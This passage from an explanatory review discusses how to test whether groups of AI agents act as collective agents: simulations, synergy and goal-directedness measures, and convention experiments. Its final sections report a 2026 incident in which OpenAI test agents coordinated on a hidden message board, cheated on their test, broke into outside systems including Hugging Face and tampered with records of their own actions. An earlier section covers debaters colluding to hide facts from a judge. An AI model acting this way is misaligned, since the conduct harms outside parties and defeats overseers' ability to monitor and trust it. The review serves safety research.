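| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. The citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same shape as the country's, so the one-agent model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from training. The model fails under random dictator because each country behaves just like one person after a draw, but a different person each time, so no stable set of preferences fits the country. Even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, because nobody can predict who will be chosen.

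Median voting is therefore the interesting case, but its result is weaker evidence than it looks. The neural network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and produces one number for each country, the ratio $A_c/B_c$. But any pollution levels are an equilibrium for some choice of these ratios. If the levels in the two-country example jumped to 10 and 1 for no sensible reason, ratios of 31 and 13 would reproduce them exactly. A flexible enough translation could thus fit countries that were not agents, as long as their pollution depended on the citizens' preferences in some regular way.

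This is an example of a general objection that the choice of abstraction is too free. Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no restrictions on the translation $\omega$ because they think suitable restrictions depend on the context. In this simulation, a suitable restriction is easy to state: a country's utility should depend only on its own citizens' preferences. Its response to events abroad would then have to come from its concern about the world total, as in the hand calculation. The experimenters partly applied this restriction when they estimated how strongly each country reacts to the total, because they changed preferences everywhere except in that country. Median voting may well pass the stricter test too, but the 88.6% doesn't establish that.

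### When a group cannot be an agent

A safety case would often need to show that a group is not a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind for strong abstractions. They show that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member has an *independent mechanism*, meaning a policy that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and if the translation loses no information about the inputs to the group's decision.

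The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each one results from some change in the detailed model. The members' policies are the same in both, so the group responds to any given input in the same way. The translation never maps two different inputs to the same one, so the response is also the same in the simple model. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently in at least two contexts, so the group can't be one.

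The translation must not merge inputs. Suppose a machine stops at red lights and continues at amber ones, and an observer records both colours as "warning". If the lights change from mostly red to mostly amber, the machine will seem to have changed its policy towards warnings, even though it has not adapted.

The result is harder to apply to language models. A deployed model normally has frozen weights, which suggests a fixed policy, but it can read that the rules have changed and act differently. An analyst could describe this as a fixed policy with a new input, or as a policy that responded to a new mechanism, and the theorem applies only under the first description. The theorem is also not a test for harm, because a set of rigid programs can crash a market without being an agent of any kind.

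### A market, a school of fish and a debate

Jørgensen and colleagues say we might intuitively see markets and schools of fish as agents, even though a market's members have different aims and a school has no leader. The test gives some surprising results when applied to simple versions of these groups.

In a competitive market where buyers will take $q$ units at a price of $10 - q$ and sellers will supply them at a price of $2 + q$, trade settles at 4 units. A single agent that maximised the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost, or $8q - q^2$, would also choose 4. If the government taxes each unit by 2, trade falls to 3 units, and the single agent would also choose 3 if it counted the tax as a cost. The market therefore passes the test for the volume of trade, although each buyer and seller pursues only their own gain. This shows that collective agency does not require a shared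 goal, and the two agents stuck on option 0 showed that a shared goal is not sufficient for it.

If the sellers formed a cartel, the market would also pass, but its utility function would instead be the cartel's profit. Trade would be about 2.7 units before the tax and 2 after it. Someone supervising a market of AI agents would find it more useful to know which goal predicts the market's response to a tax than to know that the market behaves like an agent.

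Under the conditions of the theorem, a school of fish is not a non-trivial agent if each fish follows fixed, inborn rules, such as staying close to its neighbours and turning away from threats. The school looks like a better candidate because the fish move almost as one body when they turn away from a predator, but they would go on turning away even if doing so began to attract predators. The same goes for the termite colony, if it builds by fixed rules. Over many generations the rules would change as some fish survived and others did not, so the school might count as an agent in a model that covered that longer period. Under Dennett's looser criterion, it would count as an agent even over the short period.

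The third case, debate between models, is closer to AI safety. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge, who may know less than either, reach the right answer. The method relies on each debater exposing the other's errors. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it could fail if the debaters in effect formed a collective agent with some aim other than truthful argument.

The debaters' total reward wouldn't reveal this. If one wins exactly what the other loses, the total never changes, so any behaviour is consistent with maximising it. A tester would have to propose a more specific goal, such as keeping a certain fact from the judge, and then vary how much both debaters stand to lose if the fact comes out. The test is whether the pair conceals the fact more as the stakes rise, even when one of them could win the round by revealing it. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest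 that results like their theorem could help to rule out such collusion. That help would be limited during training, when each debater's policy changes in response to the rewards and the other debater.

### Rival goals and real intentions

Excluding constant utilities rules out the lectern, but many other goals can generally still fit the same behaviour, as researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have long known. For example, suppose a country pollutes 3 units while the world total is 6. Under the pollution formula, it could have $A/B = 12$ and $D/B = 0.5$. It could also have $A/B = 6$ and not care about the world total, or have $A/B = 18$ and $D/B = 1$ and care about the total twice as much as in the first case.

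These countries behave differently only when conditions change. If the total falls to 5 because of events abroad, the indifferent country still pollutes 3 units, while the others increase to 3.5 and 4. A tester can therefore distinguish between some possible goals by intervening, whereas records of ordinary operation may never be enough. No test can distinguish between certain other goals. For example, doubling $A$, $B$ and $D$ together doesn't change the country's choices in any situation, so that ambiguity doesn't affect predictions. The danger comes from goals that produce the same behavior in every test but different behavior in deployment.

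Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a system may tie for best, and holds that the tie would itself be an objective fact. He also thinks such ties become less likely as systems become more complicated. A simple thermostat could as easily be controlling the level of water in a tank as the temperature of a room. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it becomes very hard to interpret as anything but a heating system. By the same reasoning, the behavior of a group of agents with many tools and many ways of observing the world should fit fewer plausible goals than the behavior of a group that sets a single price. But a tester has to try many of those tools and situations to benefit from this. The tester also has to fix the candidate goal beforehand, because a goal can always be adjusted afterward to fit the behavior, as with the lectern.

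Another objection is that predicting a group's behaviour by treating it as an agent doesn't show that it has intentions. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes earlier work in which Dennett treats adopting the intentional stance as a practical decision, which we can make without asking whether the object really has beliefs. On that reading, calling a group an agent describes only how we predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour.

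This concession matters little for forecasting harm. If the moderation bots respond to every change as a single political manipulator would, users face the same pressure whether or not the group intends anything. Intention matters more for assigning blame, and it can also affect the remedy. Agents that have agreed on a plan in their messages may stop if someone cuts off their communication, but agents whose separate jobs happen to produce the same overall effect would continue.

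Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, goes further and argues that the main evidence for what an organised group believes or wants should be what its members believe and intend during its internal processes, and that outside behaviour is the wrong place to start. On this view, nobody can interpret a group accurately while treating it as a black box. The advice suits a team of AI agents whose operator can read their messages and notes. It helps much less with the moderation bots, whose individual records contain nothing about politics, or with agents that belong to other companies. It would also mislead an investigator if the agents' stated reasons did not match what drove their choices.

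The formal test is also weak in such cases because its solutions are equilibria. It describes policies that have already settled, but agents that keep learning from one another can cycle without settling. The definitions do allow for agents whose responses are only approximately optimal, which would be necessary for applying the test to real language models. But someone still has to specify the game, choose the candidate goal and make the changes, and in the published examples the researchers built the whole environment themselves.

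## Can collective agency be measured?

Few real groups of AI agents will behave exactly like a single agent, so a tester needs to know how close a group comes. One measure, from the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, is the share of the prediction error that disappears when each country's citizens are modelled as a single agent. To compute it, a tester must be able to change the members' preferences hundreds of times and observe the results. Other measures require less access, in some cases only a log of what each agent did. The measures capture different aspects of agency, so a group can score high on one and low on another.

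### Synergy and redundancy

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks when a set of language models is more than a collection of individuals. His measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information.

Suppose two agents win if their guesses add up to 27, and each tosses a coin to choose between 13 and 14.

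| First agent's guess | Second agent's guess | Sum | Do they win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 26 | No |
| 13 | 14 | 27 | Yes |
| 14 | 13 | 27 | Yes |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | No |

Someone who sees only one agent's guess still faces even odds, so each guess alone provides zero bits about the outcome. The two guesses together settle it, which is worth one bit. Information that only the pair provides is *synergy*. *Redundancy* is information that either agent provides alone. If the second agent always copied the first, for example, the sum would be 26 or 28, and either guess would be enough to tell which. There is also *unique* information, which one agent provides and the other doesn't. Partial information decomposition splits the total into these parts:

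$$I(X_1, X_2;\, T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two guesses, $T$ is what we want to predict, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the unique parts, $R$ is redundancy and $S$ is synergy. For the coin-tossing pair this gives $1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1$, and for the copying pair $1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0$.

The coin-tossing agents have a full bit of synergy without coordinating, because the rule for winning depends on both guesses. To detect coordination, a tester has to look for synergy beyond what the rules of the task produce on their own.

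### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's main experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how large the group is. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 137 and every agent searches in the same way. Before long they will all guess 13, for a total of 130, then all guess 14, for a total of 140, and alternate indefinitely. They would win if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but nobody tells them who should guess which number. Human groups can reliably solve this game by settling into different roles.

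Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to keep halving the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the "theory of mind" condition (the term means the capacity to reason about what others think), agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

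The data are simply each agent's guesses, round by round. Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess and sorts the results into high and low. One test takes every pair of agents and measures the synergy in their current guesses about their joint next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs. Another test compares the group with the sum of its parts:

$$S_{\text{group}} = I(V_t;\, V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1})$$

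$V_t$ is the group's total error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess. The score is positive if the current error provides more information about the next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. It can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents each carried the same 0.05 bits about the next error, it would subtract 0.5 bits.

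A third test measures how well the guesses of three agents jointly predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the best pair among them. Chance patterns can easily look like information in games this short, so Riedl compares each result with shuffled versions of the same data. He also checks whether the agents in a group differ consistently from one another.

In the table, a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

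| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group's error predicts more than the sum of its parts | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Three agents add to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.026) | No | No |
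| Consistent differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |
| Success rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a loose collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed group, and that only the theory-of-mind prompt did so. But that condition had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy. The condition stands out because the agents' guesses predicted where the group would go next, and this predictive power came mostly from pairs of agents moving in line with each other. The groups became more orderly but did not win significantly more often.

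Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. This makes sense in a game where agents have to agree on which way to move the total but still make different guesses. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

The findings on pairwise synergy also depend heavily on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and removed simple time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the theory-of-mind groups didn't (p = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that search by halving and ignore everyone else, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). The second analysis is more relevant to coordination because it removes much of the synergy that the game itself creates. Still, the measure is not yet ready to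 support a safety claim, because its results can reverse with the choice of analysis.

Monitoring a particular group is also difficult. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the test against the sum of their parts at the 5% level, no more than we would expect by chance. The evidence for the effect comes from pooling hundreds of groups, which a researcher comparing prompts can do but a company with one team of agents can't.

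Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents, a small model, solved the game only 5.5% to 14% of the time, depending on the condition, yet 10.5% of the groups showed significant pairwise synergy. Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

A high synergy score would show that the agents' behaviour fits together in a way that studying each agent alone would not reveal. It would not show that the group has a mind, and Riedl warns against that reading because very simple systems can also produce synergy. It also would not show that the group has a goal of its own, because every agent's prompt told it to help the group reach the number, and Riedl never changed the goal to see whether the group would follow the new one.

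A low score is also weak evidence that a group lacks collective agency. If two colluding sellers always post the same price, their prices are almost purely redundant, even though the sellers act as one firm.

### Does the group outperform its best member?

A single agent allowed to guess any number up to 500 could find the target in at most nine attempts by halving the range each time. A group in Riedl's game can therefore have synergy and still do worse than one agent working alone, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure performance, and say a group has collective intelligence if, without a predefined structure for working together, it gets a better result than any member could alone.

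Experimenters tested MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary participants but posted tasks with known answers, at three levels of difficulty. The probing agents didn't guide the discussion that followed.

The hardest questions were 2,158 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. The discussion reached the correct answer on 0.14% of them. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The discussion did worse mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

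At the middle level, a post asked a primary-school arithmetic question and several probing agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no outside comments. The other ten received 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. The easiest task was to continue a count by posting the next number. Thirty-five of 50 posts received no reply. The other 15 received 17 replies, only six of which continued the count correctly.

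Li and colleagues conclude that a large population doesn't produce collective intelligence by itself. The evidence supports this for MoltBook in early 2026, but it reflects participation much more than ability, because the single models had to answer every question while agents on the network could ignore them. Only 35 of the exam questions received any comments, and on these the discussions reached three correct answers. GPT-5.2 got five right in one run and three in another, so this sample doesn't show that the discussions did worse than that model.

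The experimenters also gave nine models the discussions as extra material, after removing comments that contained explicit answers. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. With only 35 questions, these differences are also hard to interpret.

To run this kind of test, an experimenter needs permission to post in the population or some other way to do so, tasks with known answers, and scores for the members working alone. The result is the difference between the group's score and its best member's score. A large positive difference would show that the group has a capability that no member has, which matters if the capability is dangerous. It would not show that the group has a goal of its own. The failure on MoltBook also doesn't rule out that a smaller group of its agents is acting together towards a goal.

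### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself, so far in single agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's intentional stance to define a numerical measure of how well a proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The tester proposes a goal, here getting the cheese, and works out how the mouse would behave if it pursued that goal with some level of competence $\beta$ but otherwise acted as randomly as possible. For a single choice with $n$ options, the score is

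$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $S$ is what the mouse sees, $D$ is what it does, and $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted behaviour. The formula picks the level of competence that fits best and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

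$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options, while a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

The tester needs a causal model of the situation and either the system's policy or enough records of its behaviour. A high score shows that the proposed goal predicts the system's behaviour well, but not that the system is pursuing that goal, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that multiplying the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than random would distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

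In principle, we could extend MEG to a group by treating all its members' actions as one decision. Suppose two agents each guess 13 or 14, and a shared coin toss decides which agent guesses which number, so that the sum is always 27. No goal that concerns only an agent's own guess predicts that guess better than chance, so each agent scores zero for every such goal. If we treat the two guesses as one decision with four possible pairs, the agents together score 0.69 for the goal of making 27.

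But a high group score doesn't necessarily mean that anything new has appeared. If two mice in separate cages each always reach their own cheese, the pair scores 1.39 for the goal of maximising total cheese, although neither mouse affects the other. To detect emergent goals, a tester would have to compare the group's score with what the members' own goals already explain. The maximum score also rises with the number of choices, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. And the number of joint actions grows quickly with group size. Ten agents that each choose a number from 0 to 50 have more than $10^{17}$ combinations in a single round.

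A low score on a task may reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

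In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it can repeat as often as it likes. The experimenters separately test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random, so its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

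Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, and often took too few measurements, for example. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores.

To apply the ratio to a group, a tester would need to know what the group could achieve if it tried. This depends on how well the members share information and divide up the work, as well as on their separate abilities. The tester could measure this coordination with simple joint tasks like the arithmetic posts on MoltBook. Agents that attempted those problems nearly always solved them, but most posts got no response, so the agents seem to have had an ability they mostly didn't use. However, nobody had given them the goal of solving the problems, and the ratio applies only to a *given* goal. It could measure how hard a team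 works on its assigned task, but it can't identify a goal that nobody assigned.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining measures for single agents with their own framework to detect group-level goals. They don't specify how the combined measure would work.

### Separate scores for capability and alignment

Another proposal, in *Cooperation and control in delegation games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), is to score capability and alignment separately, for individuals and for the collective. In the restaurant example, individual alignment would be how closely an assistant's aims match its diner's, and individual capability would be how good it is at getting a table. Collective alignment would be how far the agents' aims agree, and collective capability would be how well they do together, given those aims. The assistants that book every table in town might do well on both individual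 scores and badly on the collective ones.

Separate scores are useful because different failures need different remedies. If agents misunderstand their owners, better instructions may help, but if they understand their owners perfectly and still get in each other's way, the problem lies in how they interact. To calculate the scores, a tester would have to know or estimate what the owners and the agents want, which is easier in a designed game than on the open internet.

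High scores throughout would not establish that a group is safe. Suppose two shops use pricing agents that faithfully pursue profit and cooperate skilfully to keep prices high. If the scores cover only the shops and their agents, they could all be high while customers pay more. High scores also would not establish that the group is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues class this work with methods that measure changes in collective capabilities, and they argue that such methods don't provide a criterion for when a group is an agent.

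### Coordination and harmful goals

A team of agents that repairs a power grid and a team that sabotages it could have the same synergy score, because synergy depends on how the members' actions fit together, not on what the actions achieve. Treating a high score as a warning would flag every well-run team.

A tester can compute pairwise synergy without any theory of what the group is trying to do, but for the same reason it can't reveal the goal. Riedl's test with three agents is closer to detecting pursuit of a goal, because it measures whether their guesses predict the group's distance from the target. But Riedl knew the target, whereas someone investigating the moderation bots would first have to think of measuring users' political views.

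MacDermott and colleagues offer a partial way around this problem. Their method can search a class of possible goals and find the one that best predicts behaviour. They give the example of a content recommender that we suspect of influencing users' preferences, though we don't know in which direction. But the search can't find a goal outside the class, and making the class very broad doesn't help. If it includes goals such as "take exactly this action in exactly this situation", any perfectly predictable machine will get the maximum score.

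Even if the list includes the right candidates, several may fit the same behaviour, as they did for the countries. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, since a system with bad objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives. The warning concerns single agents, but it should apply equally to a group that behaves like a single agent.

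For the moderation bots, a tester could tell the candidates apart by inserting posts that would greatly increase engagement but move opinion against the suspected direction. If the bots together promote these posts, engagement is the better explanation. If they bury these posts while promoting equally engaging ones on the other side, political influence predicts their behaviour better. The tester must have a specific harm in mind and be able to see how the whole group responds.

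## Have groups of AI agents already acted as one?

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Two laboratory studies, posted as preprints in 2024 and published in journals in 2025 and 2026, show that large populations of language models can settle on a common choice without being told to agree. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart organised themselves into a group with coordinators, assigned work and rules. The laboratory populations had no goal as a group, whereas the OpenAI agents pursued something together. It is unclear whether the OpenAI group had a goal of its own or its members just had the same goal.

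### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether copies of a language model can develop a convention, meaning an arbitrary habit that everyone in a group shares. Most populations had 24 agents. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its prompt didn't mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

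With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. Populations of 200 agents also did so at a similar speed. The process needs no planning. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so a letter that got slightly ahead by chance produced more matches, and more agents kept it.

The populations also favoured particular letters. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By their third encounter they chose it about 56% of the time, and populations usually settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

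Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, and that developers must also test alignment at the group level. But they also analyze how a single agent responds to each possible history. A tester who knew which histories would arise could find the bias this way without running a population, though a test of new agents with no history would miss it.

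The experimenters also took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of the population these agents had to make up to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favoured letter switched to the other one without any such agents.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

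De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed even rewards and memory in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the current opinions of all the others and prompts it to choose again. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a university announcement.

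Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. It measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion, so that $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 2$, the next agent chooses that opinion 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta = 0.5$, the figure is 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The turning point is $\beta = 1$. Full agreement requires a larger $\beta$, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

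For most models the majority force fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size above which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The evidence is weaker for groups of 1,000. In the April 2025 version of the study, the time GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree at that size came from a single run, and the Claude result came from measuring its majority force.

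Researchers disagree about what causes the limit. De Marzo and colleagues link it to the social side of the task, because the models' performance at simple counting changed little with the length of the list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis, attributes it to perception. In that account, agents recognise a three-to-one majority perfectly in a group of any size, but find a narrow majority harder to read from a longer list. If this is right, showing the agents a tally should raise or remove the limit.

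### Why agreement is not yet a shared goal

Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up, and they can predict this without ascribing a goal to the magnet. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that the results show "a basic ingredient", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. His agents had nothing to gain or lose, so the group had no outcome to pursue.

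The letter game has a payoff, but the population's agreement is explained by each agent's own aim of matching its partner. The preference for M is a better candidate for a group goal, since some populations returned to M after starting elsewhere. But a system can return to a state without having a goal, as a ball does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If the population had M as a goal, it should find another way to reach M when the usual one was blocked, or give M up if it became a disadvantage. The experiment could not show either, because the agents could only name a letter.

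Agreement can be dangerous even without a shared goal. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that, in more recent work, conformity alone led populations of individually aligned agents into stable states that were collectively misaligned, and that removing the original cause did not simply reverse the change. There is also no generally safe group size. City St George's reports in *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests* that the size at which behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding. In an experiment with mixed groups, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that language-model agents could change which conventions emerged among humans through many small, locally sensible adjustments.

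### How the OpenAI agents organised themselves

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some discovered a shared place where they could leave messages. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified because of faults in the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In trying to cheat on the test, the agents broke into outside systems and tampered with records of their own actions.

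The board began with one agent asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task and permission to use much more computation before its run ended. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator, reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. But it never commanded the whole group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the group as having several leaders, who emerged mainly because of the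 information they found and shared.

The agents also developed rules. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work, and named an "owner" for some resources. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later thanked the agent that restored it. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Agents also overwrote one another's work and complained about it.

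Some of these rules spread the way the letters did in the laboratory. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its neighbours began to leave messages there. A third agent saw a mailbox and copied it, and the practice spread. Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

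Some agents gave up their own runs, which is the behaviour that looks most like collective agency. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing and would help only the others. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and eventually seems to have agreed under pressure. Another still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

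Outside readers found these exchanges striking. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, as saying that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its infrastructure. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed to the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals.

### How the investigators worked

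Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

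Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This was too much for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model, and the rest were copies of an internal research model.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues worry that it made the agents' activities seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. This matters a great deal here because exaggerated coordination is easily mistaken for collective agency. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected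 any. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace.

The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI had also selected the transcripts for signs of contact with the board or the attack, so they couldn't be used to compare agents that joined the group with the tens of thousands that never did.

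### One agent, many similar agents, or trained cooperation

The boldest reading is that the group was a collective agent. When one agent's budget ran low, another took over its notes and continued the work. Individual agents sometimes put the group's progress ahead of their own tests, and they treated the board as an authority. In one exchange, an agent asked whether it could email an outside researcher, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack soon joined in, many dropping other projects to do so.

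The quarrels and rival coordinators don't refute this reading, since firms have both. But a group can also look unified simply because its members want the same thing. Each agent with an impossible task wanted a way to pass anyway, and a general method would have worked for all of them. Almost all the agents were also copies of one model and had similar tasks, so they would tend to reason alike and find the same plans sensible.

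The stated motives support this second reading. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and label every motive it found. Ninety-seven wanted information about how their test was graded, or access to the grading system. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

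Many of the sacrifices were also small. The two agents quoted above believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing and had little to lose. Another agent, which had invented one of the risky experiments, cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it thought it would probably pass and did not want to risk failing.

But sharing the same individual aim does not explain everything the agents did. An agent that cared only about its own test would let others take the risks and then use what they learned. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents regularly shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and some described this as altruistic. An agent with nothing at stake has no selfish reason to either grant or refuse a request for help.

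Imitation may account for some of the gap. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the majority-following in De Marzo's experiments and is close to Anderson's suggestion that contact with a group may make each agent behave worse. However, participation jumped just after an agent made a breakthrough, which gave the others a new reason to join, so the jump doesn't show how much they copied one another.

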